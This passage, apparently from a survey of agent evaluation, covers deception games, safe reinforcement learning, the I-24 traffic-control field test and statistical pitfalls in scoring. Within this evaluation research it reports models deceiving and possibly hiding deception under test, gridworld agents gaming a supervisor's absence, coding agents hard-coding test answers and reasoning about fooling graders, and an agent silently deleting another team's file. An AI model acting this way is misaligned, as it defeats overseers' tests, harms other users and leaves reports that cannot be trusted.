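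*When Agents Lie* (2026) reports the same kind of dependence across several games, with every model tested ranging from almost never breaking its commitments in some to almost always breaking them in others. It is therefore a mistake to call a model "73% deceptive" or to rank models' honesty on the basis of one game. Casey and colleagues argue that the deception rates they measured may be too low, because a model that suspects a test would hide its deception. They acknowledge that a model may also deceive more freely if it thinks it is only playing, but it is not known which effect is larger.

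The objection is therefore right about Avalon, Werewolf and Among Us, but only partly right about games like Four Bridges. In games like Four Bridges, some models deceived without being given a deceptive role or told to deceive. This is evidence that they tend to deceive, but only under conditions close to those of the test.

Evidence of capability is useful even without evidence of propensity. If a company told its sales agent to hide a fault in a product, the agent's role would require it to mislead others, much like a werewolf's, and the harm would depend on how well it could deceive. A model's tendencies can also change with further training or a different prompt. A poor result is less informative, because a model that lies badly today may do better with some written advice, as the gains in SocialGym suggest.

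The games also measure how well agents handle other agents' claims, which is useful whatever the tested agents' own tendencies are. In *AVCORP* (2026), an investigator tries to identify the Evil players in Avalon from their discussion. Too much suspicion can also harm an agent. When the informed agent in Four Bridges gave an honest warning, 44% of the agents that openly doubted it entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others.

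Finally, researchers can use the games to test remedies. Casey and colleagues found that an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, deceived in 86% of runs against a different set of opponents. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty reduced this to 0%, and a form of honesty training reduced it to 6%. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests giving a lie detector to one of two equally skilled players and seeing whether that player wins more often, which avoids having to label every lie. In Werewolf, however, the detector could succeed just by recognising who is a werewolf, so the test would have to include variations in which a player's role does not predict whether they are lying.

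## Tests of autonomous control, and policies that left the simulator

In a control task, the agent has to keep a physical system in a desired state, such as a pole balanced on a cart, a car in its lane or traffic flowing on a motorway. Any other agents are usually pursuing their own goals, not trying to defeat it. Researchers have tested some of the trained policies on real roads, so we can compare the simulated results with real ones.

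### From balancing a pole to driving within a limit

The classic example is CartPole, one of Gym's first environments. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent observes the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing, then pushes the cart left or right. The reward covers almost everything the designer wants. The agent gets 1 point per step until the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track, for at most 500 steps in the current version.

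The designer of a driving task wants the car to make progress without hitting anything. One option is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent accepts collisions in order to go faster, and if it is too large, the agent may learn to stay parked.

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two aims apart. At each step the environment returns a cost c_t as well as a reward r_t, and the designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost. The agent should find the policy π that solves

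maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ] subject to E[ Σ_t γ^t c_t ] ≤ d.

A common method trains the policy π to maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where J_R and J_C are the expected sums of reward and cost and d is the cost limit. The algorithm raises the multiplier λ while the cost is over the limit and lowers it towards zero when the cost is under. The designer can therefore choose a limit with a clear meaning and leave the algorithm to find the penalty that enforces it.

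Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, worth 10 points at an expected cost of 40, or a slow one, worth 6 points at an expected cost of 10. With a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost, the routes are worth 10 − 40λ and 6 − 10λ, so the robot always takes the fast route if λ is below about 0.13 and always takes the slow one if λ is above that. With a limit of 25 on expected cost, the best policy takes each route half the time, which gives a return of 8 and just meets the limit. But the limit applies only to the average, and the robot still takes the route with an expected cost of 40 on half its trips. A designer who can't accept that needs a hard rule that blocks some actions.

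*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of environments that track safety costs separately from reward. Simulated robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, and each unsafe step adds to the cost. Ordinary algorithms earned high rewards by ignoring the hazards. Algorithms with an adjustable multiplier stayed much closer to the cost limit, and did so more reliably than a more elaborate method designed to satisfy the constraint throughout training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to the Gymnasium interface, where `step` returns the cost as its own value, and added tasks with several agents.

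### A second score that the agent can't see

A cost limit protects only against harms that the designer thought to measure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, tests what happens when the designer missed something. It has eight small grid worlds, each with two scores. The agent learns from the ordinary reward R, but never sees the performance score R*, which reflects what the designer really wanted.

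Leike and colleagues tested two leading algorithms of the time in simulated worlds, and neither solved them satisfactorily. In one world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent's reward, R, counts only the steps and the goal, but the performance measure, R*, also subtracts points for the trapped box. In another world, R penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while R* penalises it either way. The agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

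Leike and colleagues accept that the agent has no way to learn R*, the score it is judged by, which may seem unfair. The situation is realistic, though, because designers of real systems often leave something out of the reward too. The method works in a gridworld because the designer knows exactly which side effect to look for, but nobody has a complete R* for an office or a road.

Researchers have since rewritten these environments as text for language models. This weakens the objection about fairness, because a language model has already learned a good deal about what people usually want, and a tester can also state those preferences in the instructions.

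### Specification gaming, from a boat race to current agents

*Specification gaming* means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). Human players want to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on those points, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

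Nothing in the agent's training indicated that the game was a race. Similarly, nothing in the training of the hide-and-seek seekers ruled out riding on boxes. In both cases the fault lay in the environment, and the agents' behaviour correctly solved the problem as programmed.

That explanation doesn't work as well for language-model agents. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by an institute that warns of risks from advanced AI, current agents write fixed answers into code to pass automated tests and explicitly reason about fooling the grader, sometimes even while referring to an instruction not to. ("Reward hacking" is the more common name for specification gaming in this literature.) But MIRI also cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, which suggests that models often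 treat an exploit as a legitimate solution rather than as knowing deceit.

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tool-use tasks that had natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained heavily with reinforcement learning. A closely related model without the same training cheated much less on the same tasks, so the training is a likely cause.

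The broadest comparison of newer models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched at the start of December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The tasks are ordinary, such as freeing up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. One agent given this task deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

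| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. Small differences are less reliable, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is also an average over 25 scenarios. A 4% rate could come from a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, or from one that cheats occasionally in many, and a company choosing an agent for a particular job would want to know which.

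The test also counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, which Faisal says include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The deleted file is more like the box in the corner than the boat in the lagoon, because the agent did its assigned task but damaged something else.

Finally, testers can count only the cheating they notice. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of cheating it reported from its own evaluations, but warns that its review tool may have missed others. A low rate is therefore evidence that an agent rarely cheats in the ways testers looked for. It is weaker evidence of how the agent would behave in a company's own systems, which have loopholes that testers didn't create.

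### Traffic jams on a ring road

Traffic control offers a better chance to trace a result from the simulator to real roads. Dense traffic can form stop-and-go waves even without an accident or a narrow road. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and further back cars come to a halt. In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues showed this by asking 22 people to drive round a circular track at a steady speed. A jam formed anyway and travelled backwards through the cars.

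In 2016 US researchers repeated the experiment in Arizona and found that a partly automated car could reduce the waves (Lee, Wang and colleagues, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, 2024). The car's control algorithms were designed by hand. A team at the University of California, Berkeley then built Flow, a software package that connects traffic simulators to reinforcement learning. They used it to train a controller that reproduced the Arizona result in simulation, and they extended the approach to city streets and motorways.

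*Stop-and-Go* (2020), a study of attacks on such controllers, describes the simulated ring. The learned controller observes only its own car and the car in front. It takes over after 100 seconds, when waves have formed, and needs about 50 more seconds to get all the cars nearly equally spaced and moving at around 3.8 metres per second.

Stopping a traffic wave is unusually easy on the ring because no car can enter, leave or change lanes, and a wave that passes the learned car comes round to it again. On a motorway, other drivers move into any gap that a cautious car leaves, and the wave keeps going.

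### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a group of universities and carmakers, tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Lee and colleagues describe a two-layer system. A central planner estimated traffic along the road and sent each car a target speed, and a controller in the car combined that target with what the car could sense.

The team trained the main controller in a single-lane simulator. The leading vehicle replayed a human drive recorded on the same motorway, the learned car came next, and simulated human drivers followed. The westbound recordings used for training covered 8.8 hours and 772 kilometres. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a typical version of this training with 24 followers. This version used only four recorded drives, chosen because they contained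 clear waves, and cut them into random 50-second pieces. The resulting policy still worked on drives outside the training set.

The reward for the motorway controller at each step was

r_t = 1 − c₁a_t² − c₂(v_t − v_t^plan)² − (c₃/n) Σ_i E_t^i − c₄ · 1[gap too small or too large].

a_t is the car's acceleration, v_t its speed, v_t^plan the planner's target speed and E_t^i the fuel use of vehicle i. The last term is a fixed penalty for following too closely or too far back. The fuel term increases the learned car's reward when other drivers save fuel. The reward includes safety as a penalty, whereas a constrained process would set a separate cost limit.

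Only one vehicle in this simulation learns, which is why *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as scaling up single-agent algorithms to a field test with 100 cars. The learned cars never trained with each other in simulation, so any coordination on the road had to come from the planner or from each car's response to surrounding traffic.

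Between the first designs and the road, the team changed a good deal:

- Early controllers set the car's acceleration directly. Most of the fleet were Nissan Rogues, which blocked such commands, so the final policy chose the speed and following gap for the car's own adaptive cruise control. A small circuit board carried out these choices by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons.
- The policy did not receive the exact distance to the car in front. It knew only whether the cruise control had detected one, nominally within 80 metres.
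- Fixed limits kept the requested speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. At an average of 40 mph, for example, the policy could request anything from 25 to 45 mph.
- The manufacturer's cruise control still handled emergency safety and cars that cut in.

Before settling on a design, the team compared two versions of the planner and 12 car controllers in simulated waves, bottlenecks and free-flowing traffic. They chose a learned controller and installed it in 97 of the 100 cars. More than 150 trained drivers took turns at the wheel.

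### What the motorway test measured

A new system of 276 cameras recorded every vehicle on about four miles of the road. Lee and colleagues split the data into boxes of 10 seconds by 200 metres, and for each box divided the fuel that all vehicles burned by the distance they drove. They did not measure the fuel directly but estimated it from each vehicle's movement, using models that agreed with a detailed engineering simulator to within 4% on flat roads. The result therefore also depends partly on simulation, though on a part that is well understood.

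The maps show stop-and-go waves moving backwards along the road, with higher fuel use inside them. The controlled cars did not remove the waves, and the team had not expected them to. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the cameras capture more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so the 100 controlled cars are a very small share of the traffic.

The evidence for a smaller effect comes from comparing times and places. The controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November, because drivers had become more comfortable with them and the communication had improved. At around 8:25 on the first day, there was a large area of wasteful driving where all the controllers were off, and nothing comparable appeared on the second day. Two cars with active controllers also seemed to dampen one wave on the first day, which then grew as four inactive cars passed through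 it and shrank again when it met more active ones.

These observations fit the simulator's predictions, but they are only suggestive. Two mornings can differ in many ways, and a few examples picked from a map can't rule out chance. Drivers may also have switched the controller off because traffic was already bad, in which case the inactive controller didn't cause the wave. Lee and colleagues say only that the cars may have helped.

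*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley team, later gave a more impressive figure of 15–20% energy savings around the controlled cars. This figure covers only vehicles near those cars, not the whole motorway, and traffic near them may have differed for other reasons.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used more than 500,000 recorded trips from 40 days on the same road to calculate what emissions would have been if each vehicle had driven smoothly without leaving a gap of more than 0.1 miles. Average carbon dioxide emissions, which closely follow fuel use, would have fallen by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane. The Berkeley figure is higher. The two may cover different traffic, so they don't contradict each other, but expecting savings of 15–20% across a whole road would be unwise.

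A better test would keep the same cars on the road and switch the controllers on and off at random times. Weather, the day of the week or the drivers' moods would then be unlikely to explain the difference between the two conditions.

### Speed limits set by learned agents

The I-24 cars learned alone, but a later system on the same motorway used multi-agent learning. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes agents that set the speed limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of road. The researchers trained them in a traffic simulator and deployed the policy directly. Fixed rules blocked any speed limit the traffic authority did not allow, but left the policy's choice unchanged up to 98% of the time.

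The 98% shows that the policy rarely broke the authority's rules, which is useful to know before running it every day. Traffic may not have become safer or smoother, though, since drivers can ignore a sign. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) therefore uses the camera data to assess how well the signs warned drivers of slow traffic ahead.

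### Driving learned by self-play

The CIRCLES controller handled only speed and distance. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the whole task of driving, including steering, merging and crossing junctions. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs many worlds at once and produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. During training, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of itself and used no human driving data.

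It then beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks, including tests built from recordings of real traffic. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

This is surprising because agents trained by self-play in Hanabi could hardly cooperate with anyone else. One likely reason is that the driving environment already fixes most conventions, such as lanes, signals and the direction of traffic, so separately trained drivers are less likely to learn incompatible ones. Gigaflow also varied the vehicles and the drivers' priorities, so the policy trained with both patient and aggressive copies of itself.

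The evidence for Gigaflow still comes from simulation. In these benchmarks, the other cars mostly replay a recording or follow simple rules, and a replayed car can't respond when the tested car does something odd. The policy also receives an accurate description of the vehicles around it, whereas a real car must infer this from cameras and other sensors that make mistakes. The 17.5-year figure is a good sign that the policy makes sensible decisions when it knows what is around it, but it isn't an accident rate for a car on the street.

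### Narrowing the gap between simulation and reality

A policy can fail on the road because the simulator models the vehicle inaccurately, because information arrives late or with errors, or because people behave differently from the simulated ones. The CIRCLES planner's commercial traffic data came about three minutes late. Stop-and-go waves typically move backwards at around 15 km/h, so a wave had moved about 750 metres by the time it showed up in the data. The team therefore corrected for the delay and combined the data with reports that its own cars sent every second.

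*System identification* means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator until the two agree. If ξ stands for the simulator's unknown settings, such as a car's mass or the delay before it brakes, the engineer looks for

ξ̂ = argmin_ξ Σ_t ‖ x_t^real − x_t^sim(ξ) ‖²,

where x_t is the measured state of the car at time t. The CIRCLES team modelled adaptive cruise control in this spirit, with one set of equations for holding a speed and another for holding a gap. Replaying recorded drives serves a similar purpose, because the simulated car then faces braking patterns that really occurred.

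Measurements are never perfect, and conditions change. *Domain randomisation* therefore trains the policy on many versions of the simulator at once:

maximise over π E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ],

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return in the version with settings ξ, and p is the range of versions that the designer considers possible. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies a simulated car's mass, air resistance, engine power, engine response and tyre grip, again in a task about damping traffic waves. If the range is too narrow, the real car may fall outside it. If it is too wide, the policy may become overcautious, because it has to cope with cars that don't exist.

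A simpler variant adds random noise to the policy's observations and actions. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* reviews an experiment with small model cars in which a policy trained with such noise cut travel time at a roundabout by 5% compared with one trained without it. In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019), Chalaki and colleagues replaced the random noise with disturbances from a trained adversary, and the resulting policy did better still.

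A policy can move from simulation to model cars, then to a few full-size cars and finally to a fleet, and each stage reveals problems that engineers had not anticipated or simulated. The Rogue, for example, did not accept acceleration commands, a problem that training in a simulator could not have fixed. Caltrans, California's transport department, planned controlled small-scale tests on its own roads as a step between simulation and wider use. During the Nashville test, the CIRCLES design let the team change controllers using data less than 24 hours old.

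### Why transfer was testable, and what carries over to language models

The traffic work could test a simulated result on real roads because the cars ran the same neural network that had been trained in simulation, a few equations describe how cars move and follow each other, and cameras recorded what happened to everyone on the road. But the speed limits, the car's own cruise control and a human driver who could switch the system off also shaped what each car did.

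A company can also deploy the same language model that it tested, but the harness, instructions and tools often differ, and these can change an agent's behaviour as much as the clipped speeds changed the car's. The company can test the complete system that it will release, but it has to repeat the test when the provider updates the model or the company adds a tool.

A language model's surroundings are partly easier to simulate than a car's. A coding agent can practise in a real terminal inside a container, where commands work exactly as they will after deployment, so there is no physics to model. The people it deals with are much harder to simulate. A simulated driver needs little more than a rule for speed and distance, but a customer or a rival firm's agent can argue, lie, change its mind or learn the deployed agent's weaknesses. There are no equations for this behaviour. A second language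 model can play the customer, but someone would have to check how closely it matches real customers.

An agent's performance on its task is easier to measure than the harm it does to others. It is easy to check whether a program passes its tests, or how much money is left in Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The team that lost its file from the build cache would eventually notice it was missing, but might never learn that an agent had deleted it. Companies log what their agents do, but the logs usually cover only the company's own systems, and few outsiders can read them.

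A company could still use the design that would have improved the Nashville test. It could assign a random half of its support requests to an agent and the rest to its staff, then have reviewers who don't know who handled each request check both halves for false promises and damage to other customers' accounts.

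## How scores are computed and what distorts them

Assigning requests at random would make that comparison fair, but the company would still need enough requests to rule out luck. Luck also affects tests in simulated worlds, though less obviously. A tester can run a trained agent for thousands of episodes and get a very precise average, but that average describes only one agent from one training run. If training had gone slightly differently, the agent might have learned something else.

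### The same algorithm, trained ten times

Training involves many random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the actions the agent tries while exploring. These choices come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. To find out how well an algorithm usually works, researchers have to train it with several seeds and treat each trained agent, rather than each episode, as one observation.

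In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot from OpenAI Gym, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The p-value probably exaggerates the difference, because it is calculated from many points in the same few training runs. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and other splits may have shown a smaller difference. The experiment shows that an average of five runs can be misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

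Scores also depended on the code. Three published implementations of the same algorithm, with the same network, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Few researchers at the time could have noticed such problems from their own results. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five random seeds or fewer, as did their own paper.

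### How five runs can reverse a ranking

Suppose two algorithms, X and Y, train pairs of agents for the version of the orchard where both agents receive the joint harvest. Each run ends with either a restrained pair, which harvests 18 apples, or a greedy pair, which harvests 14. X produces a restrained pair in 70% of runs and Y in 50%. X is therefore better, with a true average of 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 14 = 16.8 apples, compared with 16.0 for Y. A researcher who trains each algorithm five times might nevertheless see this:

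| Algorithm | Harvest in each run | Average | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18, 14, 14, 18, 14 | 15.6 | 14.0 to 17.2 |
| Y | 18, 18, 14, 18, 14 | 16.4 | 14.8 to 18.0 |

Y seems to be ahead, although nobody made a mistake. With five runs each, Y comes out ahead 16% of the time, and the two algorithms tie another 20% of the time. With 20 runs each, Y still comes out ahead about 7% of the time.

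A researcher could have spotted the problem from the *bootstrap intervals* in the last column. To calculate each one, a computer picks five results at random from the five observed, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Here the two ranges overlap so much that the data don't justify a ranking. An interval for the difference between X and Y would be a more direct check, since two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real.

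### The interquartile mean

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much using only a few training runs can distort published results. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent learns from two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers reported results from three or five training runs per algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

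The usual score, the median over games, varied so much between runs that some published rankings may be in the wrong order. When Agarwal and colleagues artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement reliably with the median, and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Some results were also distorted by a scoring rule similar to reporting the best score reached during training instead of the final one. An algorithm called CURL, which was scored this way, had seemed better than an older one, DER, but DER scored far higher than CURL when Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to both.

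They recommend the *interquartile mean* (IQM) instead of the median. After putting all K scores from all runs and games in order, from x₍₁₎ to x₍K₎, it discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest:

IQM = (2/K) Σ x₍k₎, for k from K/4 + 1 to 3K/4.

For example, the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 8.6 have a mean of 1.5, mostly because of the 8.6. The interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of the scores, is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.55. The median, 0.6, is also unaffected by the size of the top score, but it depends on only the middle two scores and so varies more from sample to sample.

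Agarwal and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the IQM with a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately so that every game stays in the sample. On Atari 100k, this worked well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. *Position* (2024) concludes that bootstrap intervals need far more runs, at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. It tested other ways of combining scores across environments, which may explain part of the disagreement.

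The IQM is a poor choice for questions about safety because it discards the worst quarter of the results. If one training run in five produced a controller that crashes the car, the IQM could still be excellent. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which would make the crashes visible.

### Has practice improved?

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) checked 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). A third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported very different win rates for the QMIX algorithm on the same StarCraft battles, even when they used the same version of the game and the same amount of training.

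The choice of battles can also affect which algorithm looks better. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft data, which covered 14 battles with five runs of each algorithm. QMIX beat an older algorithm, VDN, over the full set. On a selection of two easy, two medium and two hard battles, the difference disappeared, and VDN learned faster. Six battles was a normal number for a paper, so choosing such a set would not have seemed odd. The choice of environments can matter too. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that leading methods can perform worse than standard ones on other cooperative tasks.

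*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on 29 papers from April to December 2022, found little progress. It gives the share reporting a measure of spread as 33.8% in earlier papers and 31% in these. Those figures may instead be the shares that left it out, since Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of papers had no such measure, but the change is small either way.

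By 2026, faster simulators had made it easy to repeat training runs for small agents. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every standard algorithm with 20 seeds in eight environments. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. A narrow interval from three runs is still weak evidence that a result is reliable, because in two environments the first three runs happened to agree, which made the interval narrower with three seeds than with 20.

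Training a language model costs far more, so researchers may be tempted to rely on a single run, which can be badly misleading. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) based a claim on a training update that had succeeded in 0 of 14 attempts. When the researchers repeated the update with five seeds, the success rate ranged from 0.00 to 0.86, and they withdrew the claim. They also estimated that, with this much variation, an improvement of the size papers usually report is almost as likely to look like a loss as a gain in a single run.

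Scores also vary when nobody retrains the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes scoring an agent from a single run as standard practice in papers and on leaderboards. The researchers ran six language-model agents ten times each on a software-repair benchmark. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, a setting that should make the model always choose its most likely next token.

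For small gains, the number of runs required is often more than anyone will pay for. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that most small gains from reinforcement learning need many seeds. A standard formula gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, δ is the true gain, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If σ is 5 points, each method needs about 16 runs to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 98 for 2 points. Because δ is squared, halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

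### Scores that depend on the other players

More runs don't help with a problem that exists only when several agents play. In the original orchard game, where each agent keeps its own apples, a restrained agent earns 9 apples beside another restrained agent and 6 beside a greedy one. If M_ij is agent i's average return when it plays with agent j, and w_j is the share of its games with j, then its average return is

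score_i = Σ_j w_j M_ij.

The tester, or the program that arranges the matches, chooses the weights w_j. Two tests can therefore give the same agent different scores, and both scores can be correct.

A *cross-play matrix* avoids the choice by listing every M_ij. It shows which partners an agent works well with and which opponents beat it, and the worst result in an agent's row is a first hint of how exploitable it is. But ten agents already need 100 entries, and a complete table for a six-player game would need an entry for every possible group, so large competitions usually give each agent a single rating instead.

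*Elo*, which comes from chess, predicts that a player with rating R_A will score

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

against a player with rating R_B, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. After a game with result S, the new rating is R_A + K(S − E_A), where K sets how fast ratings move. An unexpected win therefore raises a rating more than an expected one. *TrueSkill* works similarly but stores two numbers for each player, an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. It also handles teams and games with more than two players.

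Both systems correct for weak opponents, which an average return does not. But they assume that skill can be ranked on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more easily. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. The table shows their win rates and the Elo ratings that best fit the results of two tournaments. Each tournament has ten players, who all meet equally often. Eight are copies of B in the first tournament and of C in the second.

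| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating with eight copies of B | Rating with eight copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | +236 | −236 |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 0 | +236 |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | −236 | 0 |

A is first in one tournament and last in the other, although none of the agents has changed. In the first tournament, the ratings predict that A will beat C about 94% of the time, but A loses 90% of those games. With one copy of each agent, all three ratings would be equal, and each agent would have a predicted 50% chance of winning every match. TrueSkill has the same weakness. More games would reduce σ, its uncertainty about each agent's rating, but a single rating per agent can't describe the cycle.

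### Errors in the environment's own code

The program that runs the game can also distort scores. Terry and colleagues found an example in a popular open-source version of Clean Up, a social dilemma in which agents clean a river. An agent cleans by firing a beam, which passes over clean tiles and stops at the first dirty one.

All agents are supposed to act at once, but the program fires their beams in a fixed order set by how it numbers the agents, so the same positions and actions can clean different numbers of tiles. Suppose two dirty tiles lie in line with agent A, and agent B can reach only the nearer one. If B fires first, it cleans the near tile, and A's beam then passes over that tile and cleans the far one. If A fires first, its beam cleans the near tile and stops there, so the far tile stays dirty.

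The bug went unnoticed for years. Terry and colleagues don't estimate its effect on published results, but an agent's number could affect how much it seems to contribute to the public good, which is what researchers use the game to measure. They argue that a turn-based interface like PettingZoo's would have prevented the bug. A simple check for any simultaneous game is to swap the agents' numbers and see whether anything else changes.

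Their other example is a game in which eight pursuers try to surround 30 targets. The pursuers moved, the targets moved at random, and then the program checked for captures. A pursuer could therefore make the right move and earn nothing because its target had moved away. Terry and colleagues removed this random part of the reward by swapping two lines of code. Averaged over four training runs, one algorithm then earned 22% more reward and another earned 16% more. Readers comparing two papers could easily mistake a difference of that size for a better algorithm.

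### MindGames

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference where most of these problems appeared together. The competition used the TextArena software, and 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. After a three-month open stage, the organisers froze the qualified teams' submissions, reset the ratings and held a final stage of 4,264 games. One division was limited to open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the other had no limit.

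Agents played four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. In a three-player iterated prisoner's dilemma, players chat before each decision. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right words from a board. Secret Mafia is a six-player version of Werewolf.

Many agents could not reliably make a legal move. The table shows the share of games with at least one recorded error.

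| Game | Open stage | Final stage | After an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | the program changes it to "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | one retry, then the player loses |
| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | an illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | one retry for a vote, then elimination; the program corrects some other moves |

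The 0% is partly due to the prisoner's dilemma program not recording invalid moves as errors. This is harmless in a contest about strategy, but anyone using the same records to measure cooperation would count unreadable output as cooperation.

### Winning because the opponent fails

In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked agent in the small-model division made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129. An opponent's fatal error ended 61 of the games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, which left little time for deception or deduction. An agent can rise in the rankings by staying in the game while others break the rules, which the organisers call an "error-survival confound".

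They conclude that error survival dominated the Secret Mafia rankings. This convincingly explains the gap between careful and careless agents, since one agent that made errors in 111 of its 132 games won only 13.6% of them. But it doesn't explain the order among the careful agents. The third-ranked agent made no errors and benefited from opponents' fatal errors about as often as the winner, yet it won 46.2% of its games and the winner won 73.1%. Better strategy may account for some of that difference.

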